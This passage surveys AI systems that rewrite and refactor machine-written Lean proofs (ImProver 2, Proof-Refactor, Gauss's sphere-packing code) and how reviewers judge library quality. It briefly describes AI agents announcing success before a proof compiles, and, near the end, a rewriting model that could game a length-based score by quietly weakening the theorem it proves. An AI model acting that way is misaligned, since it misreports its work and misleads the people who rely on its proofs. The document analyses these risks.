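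The shortened proof is still hard to read. The pair (a, b) is named `b`, so the numbers a and b appear as `b.1` and `b.2`, and sometimes as `b.fst` and `b.snd`. The common divisor g is named `Y`. The proof also still shows what follows if ab + 1 divides g before proving that it does. Lacker had suggested on the forum that AlphaProof leaves steps in the order its search found them, where a person would rearrange them. The length measure gave the model no incentive to rearrange steps or rename variables.

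For problem 6, the model that reduces named lemmas changed little, and Ahuja and colleagues themselves call its effect negligible. The main difference is near the end, where the proof shows that no number smaller than 2 will do. The example is

$$f(x) = -x + 2\lceil x\rceil,$$

where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number. For this function, f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is a whole number and 2 otherwise. The earlier version counts these values with several library lemmas about finite sets. The rewrite gives the set of values a name, `S`, and shows that 0 and 2 both belong to it, which is easier to follow. But the part it replaced contains facts with sensible names, `h2nat` and `h2int`, unlike anything else in the proof. These probably come from the update by hand, in which case the model's best change was to text that people had written. In the rest of the proof, even `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` is still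 there.

The rewrite for modularity is the most useful of the three for a reader. It replaces many of the facts named `this` with descriptively named ones. For example, `h_two_values` is the fact that f(r) + f(−r) is always either 0 or one other fixed value, which is the main point of the first half. Similarly, `h_model_aqua` is the claim that the example function is aquaesulian. AlphaProof supplied the function and proved the required property some lines later, but never stated the claim. The rewrite states and proves it in one place, so a reader can see what the example is for.

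The names `h_step_i`, `h_step_iv` and `h_test_a` are less helpful. They keep the facts from shadowing one another but don't describe them. The long series of substitutions is unchanged, as are the calls to `simp_all` that hide how each case ends.

The modularity score doesn't reflect these changes very well. By the paper's definition, a new name doesn't affect the score, and the content of `h_two_values` was already an unnamed claim in the original. The three extra points should therefore come from newly separated subproofs such as `h_model_aqua`. Most of the renaming didn't raise the score, though it probably helps a reader more than the separated subproofs do.

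All three rewrites are somewhat easier to follow than the originals, and the shorter proof of problem 2 no longer includes an argument that contributes nothing to the result. None is close to what a person would write for others to read. Myers wrote such proofs of all three problems for Mathlib, based on official solutions. ImProver 2 partly achieved the clean-up that Rute had in mind. In problem 6 it didn't attempt what Gross had described, which was to replace the existing argument with a better one, and none of its three measures tests for that directly.

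The case study is a qualitative test. The paper includes no rewrite of problem 1, doesn't say whether the group tried other combinations of problem and measure, and has no ratings from Lean maintainers or other readers. It also reports no rewrites of AlphaProof's proofs by GPT-5-high, which did better on the research proofs when given the same context.

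## Proof-Refactor: moving parts of a proof into general lemmas

The subproofs that ImProver 2 adds stay inside a single proof, so no other proof can use them. Proof-Refactor, which Fu and colleagues posted in June 2026, moves parts of a proof into separate helper lemmas and tries to make each lemma more general than the passage it came from. Zhou and colleagues had already extracted theorems from existing proofs, but without generalizing them. Proof-Refactor has no shortening stage. Once a proof works, people often look for its reusable parts and rebuild the proof around them, and Proof-Refactor's steps imitate this process.

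### The four phases

Each phase is a separate session of the coding agent Claude Code, which can get goals and error messages from Lean and search Mathlib. Only the Lean file passes from one session to the next, so a later session starts without the earlier conversation.

In the first phase, a second language model reads the proof and proposes passages that might make good lemmas. The agent then runs a tool called `lean_extract` on each passage to produce a draft theorem. If the passage proves a goal, the draft states that goal. If the passage only changes the goal, say from 2a = 2b to a = b, the draft states that the new goal implies the old one. The draft keeps only the variables and assumptions that the passage uses.

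In the design phase, the agent groups similar drafts and, guided by Mathlib search results, writes the statements of the lemmas the file should contain. It puts `sorry` in place of the proofs and notes which lemmas depend on which. Grouping removes duplicate arguments. In the proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s, for example, one general lemma can replace the drafts from the two directions.

In the third phase, the agent proves the new lemmas, starting with those the others need. The old passages usually supply the idea, even where their code no longer fits the more general statement. In the last phase, the agent rewrites the main proof to call the lemmas, deletes the drafts and adds explanatory comments. Neither the lemmas nor the main proof may rely on a draft.

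Fu and colleagues use a second model because the agent's own session fills up with search results, error messages and half-repaired code. Deciding how to state a lemma requires a view of the whole argument, and they argue that the agent designs worse lemmas when it also has to edit and check the proof. The second model works in its own context and advises on which passages to extract and how to state the lemmas, while the agent does the editing and checking. After the design phase, the agent consults it only rarely, when a lemma needs revision or is too hard to prove.

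### How much repetition there is to remove

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured repetition in several collections of Lean proofs, including AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam, which also supplied some of Proof-Refactor's test proofs. Aryal's program first removes every intermediate claim from a proof by copying the claim's proof to each place that uses it. It then finds identical parts in the expanded proof and calculates how much space would be saved by proving each of them once. The intermediate claims in AxiomProver's proofs achieve 30% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for those in Mathlib's proofs.

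Among proofs of at least ten steps, 73% of AxiomProver's contain at least one claim, compared with 17% of Mathlib's. But AxiomProver uses 86% of its claims exactly once, and a claim used once cannot save space. As a result, 67% of AxiomProver's proofs are larger with their claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A claim can still help the reader without saving space, and three-quarters of Mathlib's claims are also used only once.

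Proving each repeated part once would shrink AxiomProver's expanded proofs by only about 12% on average, and some of the repetition is in material that automated tactics generate, where an author can't name the repeated parts. However, Aryal counts parts as repeated only if they are identical, so the two directions of s ∩ t = t ∩ s would not count because s and t are swapped. The measurements therefore exclude repetition that only a general lemma can remove, and Aryal describes measuring that repetition at this scale as an open problem.

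### A lemma copied from a proof and two general ones

The main example in Proof-Refactor is problem B6 of the 1968 Putnam. The theorem is that for any sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any Kₙ. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already cover it.

Suppose such a sequence exists. A compact set of rationals never contains all the rationals in an interval, so for each n there is a rational qₙ within 1/(n + 1) of 0 that lies outside Kₙ. The points qₙ converge to 0, so the set S = {0, q₀, q₁, …} is compact. Some Kₙ must then contain S, but qₙ is in S and not in Kₙ, a contradiction.

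More than half of the machine-written proof's 86 lines show that S is compact, working directly from the definition. The proof takes an arbitrary collection of open sets that covers S and picks one that contains 0. That set also contains all but finitely many of the qₙ. For each remaining qₙ, the proof picks an open set from the collection containing it, then checks that this finite selection covers S.

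Fu and colleagues compared Proof-Refactor with a baseline in which the same coding agent refactors the proof in a single session. The baseline's version has 84 lines. It moves the compactness argument into a lemma and copies most of the code. In simplified notation, the lemma is:

```lean
lemma isCompact_zero_union_range (q : ℕ → ℚ)
    (h : ∀ n, q n ∈ ball 0 (1 / (n + 1))) :
    IsCompact ({0} ∪ range q)
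```

Here `ball 0 r` is the set of points less than r away from 0. The main theorem is easier to follow because it now calls a lemma with an informative name. But the lemma is limited to rational numbers, sequences that approach 0, and one kind of set. It is close to what Proof-Refactor would treat as a first draft.

Proof-Refactor's version has 52 lines and two lemmas. One states that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The other, again simplified, is:

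```lean
lemma tendsto_of_mem_ball_one_div_succ [PseudoMetricSpace α]
    (x : α) (q : ℕ → α)
    (h : ∀ n, q n ∈ ball x (1 / (n + 1))) :
    Tendsto q atTop (nhds x)
```

This lemma applies to any space α that has a notion of distance. If the nth term of a sequence is always within 1/(n + 1) of a point x, the sequence converges to x. The main proof uses the lemma to show that q converges to 0. A single Mathlib theorem then completes the proof, because a convergent sequence together with its limit forms a compact set. These steps replace the entire argument about open covers.

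Another proof could use this lemma for a sequence of real numbers that approaches 5 by supplying the real numbers and 5. The baseline's lemma would need a new statement and proof. The general lemma's conclusion, that the sequence converges, is also more useful. Mathlib has many theorems about convergent sequences, so a proof can use this conclusion to derive many results besides compactness.

The lemma still uses the specific bound 1/(n + 1) from the original proof, although any bound that tends to 0 would work. Mathlib already has the fact that 1/(n + 1) tends to 0 and standard theorems for deducing convergence from such a bound, but Proof-Refactor proves the lemma from the definition of convergence. A Mathlib reviewer might well ask whether the library needs the lemma.

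### Lemmas that preserve a detour

In another published example, extraction gave an unnecessary step more prominence. Problem A2 of the 1971 Putnam asks for all polynomials P with P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1. The only one is P(x) = x. The proof defines a sequence by

$$a_0 = 0,\qquad a_{n+1} = a_n^2 + 1,$$

and shows that it keeps increasing and that P(aₙ) = aₙ for every n. The polynomial P(x) − x then has infinitely many roots, so it must be zero.

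The original proof shows that the sequence never repeats a value by using the same induction twice, once for each order of two terms. Both rewrites replace the two inductions with a library theorem about increasing sequences. The baseline also adds comments and removes some unused facts, but it creates no lemmas.

Proof-Refactor creates four. One is a general fact about the roots of polynomials, which is no longer limited to real coefficients. Two others are specific to the sequence: its terms are never negative, and it increases. The lemma that it increases has the first fact as an assumption, but it doesn't need it, because

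$$t^2 + 1 - t = \left(t - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac34 > 0$$

for every real number t. Nothing else in the proof uses the fact that the terms are never negative, so that lemma could go. The original proof contained the same detour, and the baseline kept it too. But in Proof-Refactor's version, it has a name and a description of its own, so a reader is more likely to take it for an essential part of the argument.

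### Scores on 108 proofs

Fu and colleagues tested the system on 96 machine-written proofs of PutnamBench problems and on AxiomProver's 12 Putnam 2025 proofs, which Axiom Math had released with *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Some of AxiomProver's proofs were already split into many pieces, such as the 652-line proof of problem A1, in which Axiom Math lists 23 theorems. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

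The baseline had the same access to Lean, along with lean4-skills, a set of instructions and tools for Claude Code. Freer (2025), who created lean4-skills, wrote in *Lean Skill for Claude Code* that it makes Claude less likely to announce success without recompiling, or while the proof still contains `sorry` or extra axioms. People already used lean4-skills for formalization, so this comparison is more informative than one with a bare prompt.

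An LLM judge, separate from Claude Code and able to search Mathlib, scored each rewrite from 1 to 5. Its rubric had five parts with three questions each. In the table, "signature" means the statement of a lemma with all its assumptions.

| Part of the rubric | Main concern | PutnamBench, baseline | PutnamBench, Proof-Refactor | Putnam 2025, baseline | Putnam 2025, Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
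| Structure | The main proof reads like an outline | 3.80 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.31 |
| Signature quality | Lemma statements are natural and general | 3.46 | 4.14 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Tactic quality | Automation doesn't hide the main steps | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| Reuse | Lemmas have a purpose and might serve elsewhere | 3.84 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 4.29 |
| Human readability | A person could follow and maintain the proof | 3.67 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
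| Average | | 3.75 | 4.19 | 3.96 | 4.27 |

The average gain on PutnamBench is a little less than half a point per question, and half a point is the smallest step the judge could award. Signature quality improved most on both collections, which fits the B6 example. Tactic quality improved least, as expected from a system that reorganises the argument but does little to polish individual steps.

The judge's rubric gives no credit for a proof being shorter or having more lemmas, and it penalises unused lemmas and lemmas that merely wrap another one. The measures in ImProver and ImProver 2 could reward such lemmas.

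Proof-Refactor reduced the proofs' word count by 6.5% on PutnamBench and 4.5% on Putnam 2025, while the baseline reduced it by 4.0% and 8.3%. So on Putnam 2025, the rewrites the judge preferred were longer than the baseline's.

### How reliable the judge is

Fu and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on 28 problems, and the two agreed on 21 of them (75%). With so few problems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 57% to 87%. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which rewrites the reviewers preferred. If they chose Proof-Refactor's version 21 times, a judge that always chose it would also agree with them 75% of the time.

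The rubric could favour Proof-Refactor in two ways. It labels the rewrites `benchmark_refactor` and `proof_refactor_pipeline` and has the judge calibrate their scores against each other, so the judge could probably tell which system was the new one. Many of the questions also concern helper lemmas, which Proof-Refactor is designed to produce. The baseline improved the proof of the 1971 problem without adding any lemmas, and it isn't clear how the judge should score that rewrite on questions about lemma signatures.

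A larger test of LLM judging gives the method some support. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 theorems and definitions that their authors had revised substantially during Mathlib's review. Each of six models scored the first version and the accepted version separately, without being told that another version existed. The models scored the accepted version higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases. In one case, the first version rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, and every model found the existing theorem and marked the proof down in every run. Access to the library clearly matters for judging reuse, and Proof-Refactor's judge also had it.

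But Caldwell also found that the scores were noisy. Running a model again on the same pairs reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. One comparison between two versions of the judge was statistically significant in one run (p = 0.006) but not in another (p = 0.34). Averaging over 96 proofs reduces much of this noise, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole PutnamBench gain. The results on 12 proofs are less reliable. Averaging also can't remove a consistent bias toward one system's style.

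In a talk abstract, Freer (2026) proposed judging such workflows partly by whether the person doing the formalization can still understand the proof. The rubric's readability score is a language model's estimate of that understanding. Testing the estimate properly would require asking people to explain or modify the rewritten proofs.

### What happened without the second model

To measure the second model's contribution, Fu and colleagues removed it and ran the four phases again on the Putnam 2025 proofs and 48 of the PutnamBench proofs. They report an average score 0.55 below that of the original proofs, with the biggest drop in structure. That would mean that the rewriting had left the proofs worse organised than it found them. But the figures they give for the full system in the same comparison don't fit this description:

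| Part of the rubric | Gain over the baseline on 96 PutnamBench proofs | Full system in the second-model test | System without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.93 |
| Signature quality | +0.68 | +0.68 | −0.30 |
| Tactic quality | +0.22 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Reuse | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.50 |
| Human readability | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.67 |
| Average | +0.45 | +0.31 | −0.55 |

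The full system's reported gains over the original proofs are identical to its gains over the baseline in all five parts of the rubric. This is very unlikely, because the two comparisons used different sets of problems, so the test seems to repeat the earlier figures. Its overall average of +0.31 matches the gain over the baseline on the 12 Putnam 2025 proofs, but the five figures above it average 0.44, and the rubric defines the overall score as their average. The figures for the system without the second model do match their reported average of −0.55.

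So it is unclear whether that system's rewrites scored below the original proofs or below the baseline's rewrites. If they scored below the originals, the agent would have done better to leave the proofs alone. If they scored below the baseline's, they may still have improved on the originals, but a single ordinary session would have produced better rewrites. Either way, there is no evidence that dividing the work into four phases helps by itself.

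This also affects the main result, because the baseline had no second model to consult. Proof-Refactor's higher scores could come mostly from the advice rather than the phases. A baseline with the same adviser would help separate the two effects. Another useful test would replace the adviser with a fresh session of the agent's own model. If that worked equally well, it would support the explanation that a crowded context harms design; otherwise, the benefit probably comes from the second model's own abilities.

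The win and loss rates from the same test are no clearer. The full system won on 39.1% of problems and lost on 52.2%. Without the second model, it won on 30.4% and lost on 69.6%. Fu and colleagues don't specify which proofs it won or lost against. The test was supposed to cover 60 problems, but if each rate is a share of the same set, the only totals up to 60 that fit all four percentages are 23 and 46. With 46 problems, the full system would have won 18, lost 24 and tied 4.

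The +0.31 average probably comes from the 12 Putnam 2025 proofs, and the win and loss rates from a larger set. If both described the same results, the system's wins would have to be much larger than its losses, since it lost more often than it won. For example, losses of 0.2 points each would require wins of about 1.1 points each.

Both readings of the loss rate are bad for Proof-Refactor. If the opponents were the original proofs, the judge rated more than half of the rewrites as worse than the originals. If the opponents were the baseline's rewrites, Proof-Refactor lost to a single session more often than it won, and its higher average depends on a minority of large wins.

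Lean can't detect when a rewrite is correct but worse organised. ImProver and ProofOptimizer avoid the equivalent problem by computing a score and keeping the old proof unless the score improves. Proof-Refactor could use its judge in the same way, but it would probably have to score every proof several times because of the noise Caldwell found.

### Whether other proofs would use the lemmas

Part of the rubric's reuse score is the judge's guess at whether other proofs could use a lemma. LEGO-Prover's results are a reason to be cautious about such guesses. This AI prover for Isabelle, another proof assistant, saves lemmas to use later. According to *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), the prover learned over 20,000 lemmas and gave 1,233 of them to the model that wrote the final proofs. Only one of those 1,233 appeared in more than one solution, and it appeared in two.

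A follow-up analysis, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), also checked for a looser kind of reuse, in which the prover copies a lemma and edits it slightly. It presents evidence that LEGO-Prover used relevant lemmas for individual problems, but none that the prover reused lemmas across problems, even with edits.

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had more success by generalising from many problems at once. For each area of mathematics, it tries to prove about a hundred training theorems and collects the intermediate results. It groups those with similar meanings and has a language model propose a general lemma for each group. It then removes near-duplicates and keeps only the lemmas it can prove in a library. It repeats this cycle, dropping the least-used lemmas when the library is full to keep it below 100. Most of the remaining lemmas are well-known theorems in a clean form.

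DreamProver proved 181 of 303 other problems in number theory, inequalities and combinatorics. Hilbert proved 136 with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hilbert also splits problems into parts, but it doesn't carry lemmas from one problem to the next. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the lemma library may not account for the whole difference.

DreamProver can identify facts that several theorems have in common, and it can discard lemmas that turn out to be useless. Proof-Refactor works on one file at a time, so it has to choose generalisations without evidence that others will want them. Fu and colleagues note that it can also reject a useful lemma for being specific to the problem. They don't test whether the lemmas from one of their 108 files help with any of the others. They recommend treating the lemmas as drafts until someone has decided whether they belong in a shared library.

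## Turning machine-written research proofs into library code

In February 2026, the maintainers of a research project had to decide which parts of about 60,000 lines of Lean code belonged in a shared library. An AI system had written most of the code.

### The sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill a space without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 by proving that the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384 (about 25%) of the space, is the densest possible. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the proof in Lean.

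Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe the argument. It starts from a bound that Cohn and Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f on d-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing in that space is denser than

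$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}\cdot \operatorname{Vol}(B),$$

where B is a ball of radius 1/2. Viazovska found a function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384. It combines two pieces, a and b, with â = a and b̂ = −b.

By early 2026 the human contributors had written about 20,000 lines, including the key definitions and the statement of the main theorem. They also had a blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The missing parts included the proofs that â = a and b̂ = −b. These proofs require deforming a path of integration that touches the real line, where the functions involved are undefined.

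In autumn 2025, the American company Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to fill 30 of the Sphere Packing Project's `sorry` placeholders, and then stopped writing. According to a blog post by the project's maintainers, Hariharan learned on 30 January that Gauss had finished the proof for dimension 8. This took Gauss five days and brought the project to about 80,000 lines, which a compression and refactoring pass then reduced to 60,000.

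People gave Gauss a few technical instructions. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a forum thread that Hariharan (2026) opened, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said these were to upgrade to a newer version of Lean, convert the files to Lean's module system, and correct a tactic for complex arithmetic. Poiroux said the company gave no mathematical hints and didn't change the blueprint.

Gauss also proved the 24-dimensional case, using only the published paper. Poiroux told Scientific American that this proof has around 120,000 lines, and Math, Inc. (2026) put the total for both dimensions at about 200,000. In *Formalizing modular forms*, Loeffler (2026) gives 200,000 lines for dimension 8 alone, cut to 50,000 by April, but the 200,000 is probably the total for both dimensions. Loeffler called the shorter code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

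### What was wrong with the code

The project's page, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, requires every contribution to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval. Gauss's code had not met these requirements when the company and the maintainers announced the result. Three days later, the main theorem in the project's main branch still ended in `sorry`, because the finished proof was in a separate proposal.

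Chris Birkbeck, one of the maintainers, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to list the definitions that Gauss had added. Codex counted 161, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly simple, like this one for the complex numbers with positive real part:

```lean
def rightHalfPlane : Set ℂ := {u : ℂ | 0 < u.re}
```

A library normally gives each definition a set of basic lemmas, called its API, so that later proofs can use the definition without unfolding it. Most of Gauss's definitions had no API, so the only way to prove anything about them was to unfold them. Kevin Buzzard wrote in the thread that definitions like these are "in some sense making your life worse", though they may help to organise a proof.

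Birkbeck did find one definition with an API, `cuspWidth`, but Mathlib already had a more general version. Gauss's version applies to groups of 2×2 integer matrices with determinant 1, while Mathlib's applies to groups of invertible 2×2 real matrices.

Hariharan and colleagues found other faults of the same kind. Gauss repeated local patterns where a person would have written one lemma. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, and others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. It also proved special cases of results already in Mathlib, such as the Fourier transforms of Gaussian functions with particular variances.

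The pass that removed 20,000 lines also deleted a result that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. Gauss had proved, in much greater generality than the main theorem needs, that certain spaces of modular forms (the functions from which Viazovska built a and b) are finite-dimensional. Birkbeck asked for the result back, and Poiroux restored it within the hour. A program that minimises length is likely to delete a theorem that nothing else in the project uses, but for a library such a theorem may be the most valuable part of the code.

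Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Much of the work still remained, and the maintainers planned to shorten the code further, generalise it and reorganise it with volunteers at weekly online meetings.

Hariharan calls this work canonisation. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a talk from August 2026, the part about sphere packing is titled "Canonising a Verification". Gauss had supplied the verification, a proof that Lean accepts. But nobody had seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the participants wanted to understand the result better and build a library that later projects could use. Canonising the proof, in this sense, means giving it definitions, lemmas and a layout that other people will want to keep. The talk's last part, "Towards Autocanonisation", looks ahead to automating that step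 as well.

### What a library reviewer asks for

The most detailed published review of such code is in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, for which Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in graduate-level algebraic geometry. A sheaf on a space attaches data, such as a group of functions, to each open set. Its cohomology is a sequence of groups H⁰, H¹, H², ... that measure how far local data fail to fit together globally. The theorem states that, for a large class of spaces, Hⁿ is zero when n exceeds the dimension of the space.

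Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement by hand and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, the agent had about 5,000 lines without a `sorry`. One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing them as library code.

Mathlib's names describe what a result or object is, so that people can find it. The agent called one definition `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, although the definition has nothing to do with sheaf cohomology, filtered colimits or H¹. The agent probably named it after the part of the proof where it was needed.

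**Duplicates.** That same definition is equivalent to `sheafSections`, which Mathlib already has. Besides adding lines, a duplicate can cause especially confusing error messages. Lean automatically looks up some facts about an object, such as the fact that a map respects addition. If the original and the copy each have their own version of such a fact, Lean may not treat the two versions as the same, even after someone has proved that the objects are equal.

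**Generality.** Several of the agent's theorems assumed a short exact sequence (a standard way of linking three sheaves) that came from one particular construction, although they were true for every short exact sequence. In other places the agent set out to prove x = y, noticed that it needed only "if x = 0 then y = 0", and proved that weaker statement instead.

**Definitions.** One definition stated roughly that n is less than the dimension of X. With an invented name, it looks like this:

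```lean
def BelowDim (n : ℕ) (X : TopCat) : Prop :=
  n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

The definition saves a little typing, but what tactics such as `simp` do next depends on the form of the goal. A tactic that works on an inequality written with `<` may fail when the same inequality is written with `BelowDim`.

The file names were confusing, and facts about cohomology were scattered through files on other subjects. The reviewer asked for a dedicated set of lemmas about cohomology so that later files would not have to unfold its definition.

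Most of these requests conflict with the rules of Proof-Refactor and ProofOptimizer, which leave existing definitions and lemma statements unchanged. Under those rules, a model can't delete a duplicate definition or replace a narrow lemma with a general one. A library clean-up has to change the intermediate statements and keep only the final theorem fixed. Ilin and Nugent could safely allow such changes because their main statement uses only definitions from Mathlib. The sphere-packing theorem depends on the project's own definitions, so the maintainers had to check that Gauss had not changed those definitions.

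Code can meet all these standards and still stay outside Mathlib. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes a number theory library that Tan completed without any language model. Only a few of its lemmas went into Mathlib, and Tan discusses the tension between moving results there and keeping them in a separate library.

### How much of the clean-up models could do

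Ilin and Nugent turned the review into a checklist and had Claude and Codex work through it for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the result.

The agents did well when the reviewer asked for something specific. They reorganised the files, gave them sensible names, wrote readable documentation and made every generalisation the reviewer had requested, including some that required large changes elsewhere. But when the reviewer asked them to find other theorems that were too narrow, they made only a few artificial changes.

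Definitions hardly improved. The agent created 62, and the reviewer judged only one to be done correctly. That one describes the inclusion of a closed set into a space, and the agent probably copied it from Mathlib's corresponding construction for open sets.

The agents collected the cohomology lemmas in one file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But whenever a proof needed another fact about cohomology, they added it to the file, which grew to almost 800 lines. A person would have looked for a small set of basic properties from which the others follow. The agents did better with the dimension of a space, a much simpler notion.

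Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether a task has a clear test for completion. An agent can confirm that an old name no longer appears or that a theorem now has a weaker assumption. Whether a definition is good depends on proofs that nobody has written yet.

A clear test can also improve the organisation of a proof indirectly. While first proving the theorem, the agent kept raising Lean's limit on computing work, at times to 12.8 million heartbeats, more than 60 times the default. One of the researchers then told it to make everything compile within the default limit. Removing the higher limits increased the number of `sorry` placeholders from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas, which is the kind of change a reviewer would have requested.

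The project's recorded use of Claude would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, although the researchers used a $200 subscription. The study covers only one theorem, and the reviewer was also an author and knew which version came second. The work ended on 1 May 2026, and newer models may choose better definitions. But the finding fits Birkbeck's experience with Gauss, a different system working on a different theorem.

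Other projects are trying to build the standards into the process. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes a "simplifier" agent instructed to make code acceptable to Mathlib. Its instructions cover naming, imports and leftover debugging commands, all of which an agent can check. The agent must also make results as general as possible while preserving every statement. It can do both by proving a general lemma and deriving the old one from it, but then the narrow version remains in the file.

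In *Autoformalizing the calculation of $\pi_3(S^2)$* (2026), a group used Codex to formalize a classical result in topology with Agda, another proof assistant. They won't consider the project complete until it has contributed to Agda's agda-unimath library, and they acknowledge that the raw code doesn't meet the library's standards. They propose to extract better code in a series of small contributions and to do some of the reviewing themselves to reduce the maintainers' work.

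*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive that largely avoids this burden. AI agents collect openly licensed Lean projects, repair them when Mathlib changes, and regularly rewrite the code so that it is shorter, compiles faster and uses less memory. Automatic style checks and language models replace human reviewers. The archive has 3.2 million lines, and the agents have moved it to a newer version of Lean six times. Ilin and Nugent think that code with too many narrow lemmas could still be useful in such a repository, since an agent can search them all. A person who wants to learn or extend a theory needs a much smaller selection of lemmas.

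### Repair the code or start again

In spring 2026, Hariharan and colleagues were still cleaning Gauss's code to bring it up to Mathlib's standards. By October, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the team had concluded that the cleanup wasn't worth the effort and that it was better to throw the code away and do the work properly, still with ample help from AI. The paper's seven writers are experienced Lean users, and one of them, Jeremy Avigad, is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so they probably know the project well.

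Their main reason is that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. When a theorem is already beyond serious doubt, a formal proof is useful only for what people can do with it afterwards, such as generalizing the result or connecting it to other areas. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a project led by Terence Tao that formalized a theorem in combinatorics with an upper bound of 2K¹². Someone later noticed that changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 lowered the exponent from 12 to 11, and updating the formal proof seems to have been fairly easy. An update like this is possible only if people can find the constant and follow what depends on it.

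Ilin and Nugent's review helps explain why starting again can take less work. If a definition is too narrow, someone has to write the general version, prove how the two are related, and transfer every useful theorem to it. They note that this can be harder than redoing everything. The existing proofs also matter less than they used to, since a system that proved the theorem in five days can presumably prove it again from better definitions. Throwing away Gauss's code loses fairly little, as long as people keep the blueprint and the human-written definitions Gauss relied on.

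Avigad and colleagues worry more about what happens at a larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had verified Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with 13 million lines of code, more than six times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize a more modern proof, praised the result and carried on with the project. Ilin and Nugent's expert took a week to review 5,000 lines. At that pace, reviewing Claude's proof would take one person about 50 years.

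Later that month, Asher (2026) called for a formal library of all known mathematics in *Formalize everything, now!*, arguing that AI systems can now produce one. Avigad and colleagues share the goal but object to the hurry. They write that "[a] lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," and fear that a huge library nobody uses would waste money, discourage careful work and make a second attempt harder to start.

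That sentence is about existing results, but the case for quick, untidy proofs is strongest for new ones. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) explains to mathematicians how to check their own papers, and includes prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that depends on nothing outside Mathlib. The guide treats the result as a "one-off" verification, in which the quality of the code matters little because its only purpose is to make the theorem compile.

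Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how formal verification helps during research. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six nearly independent parts that must all fit together at the end. Verifying these parts along the way gives the researchers results they can rely on, so they can take bigger risks elsewhere. Nobody needs to maintain the proof code for years, and cleaning it up would delay the answer the researchers wanted.

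The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Avigad and colleagues accept that the formal proof mattered when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because the accompanying written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Taylor thinks that formalizing a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because a person has to find the best statement and the most efficient proof. He also reports that the quality of AI-written Lean code improved dramatically between February and November 2026, which might eventually make repair more attractive.

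David Muñoz-Lahoz, one of the guide's three authors, has also worked with AI to build a library for Banach lattices, a subject in functional analysis. He had the core theory in place within two months. Unlike the sphere-packing clean-up, this project aimed at reusable code from the start.

Liehr and colleagues insist that a person read at least the statement of a one-off proof. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the author has to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn to do this with confidence.

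## Whether the rewritten proof still proves the same statement

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement currently in the file and has no record of earlier versions. If a model changes the statement during a rewrite and supplies a proof that fits the new one, Lean accepts the result. If a person had checked that the original statement matched the theorem in a paper, that check may no longer apply. Statement preservation, the requirement that a rewrite prove the original statement, therefore needs a separate test.

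If a system checks only whether a proof compiles and how long it is, a rewriting model can score better by weakening the theorem, because an easier theorem usually has a shorter proof. A model can also change the statement by accident, for example by leaving out part of the conclusion when it retypes a long theorem.

### Weaker, equivalent and stronger statements

The earlier theorem states that s ∩ t = t ∩ s for any two sets of natural numbers. A version that also assumes s is finite is weaker, because it follows from the original but doesn't imply it. Mathlib's version, which covers sets of any kind of object, is stronger, because the original is a special case of it. A version stating that each x is in s ∩ t exactly when it is in t ∩ s is equivalent to the original, because each implies the other.

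"Follows" here has to mean "follows by a short argument that uses the other statement". Strictly speaking, any two proved theorems imply each other, because the proof of one doesn't need to assume the other.

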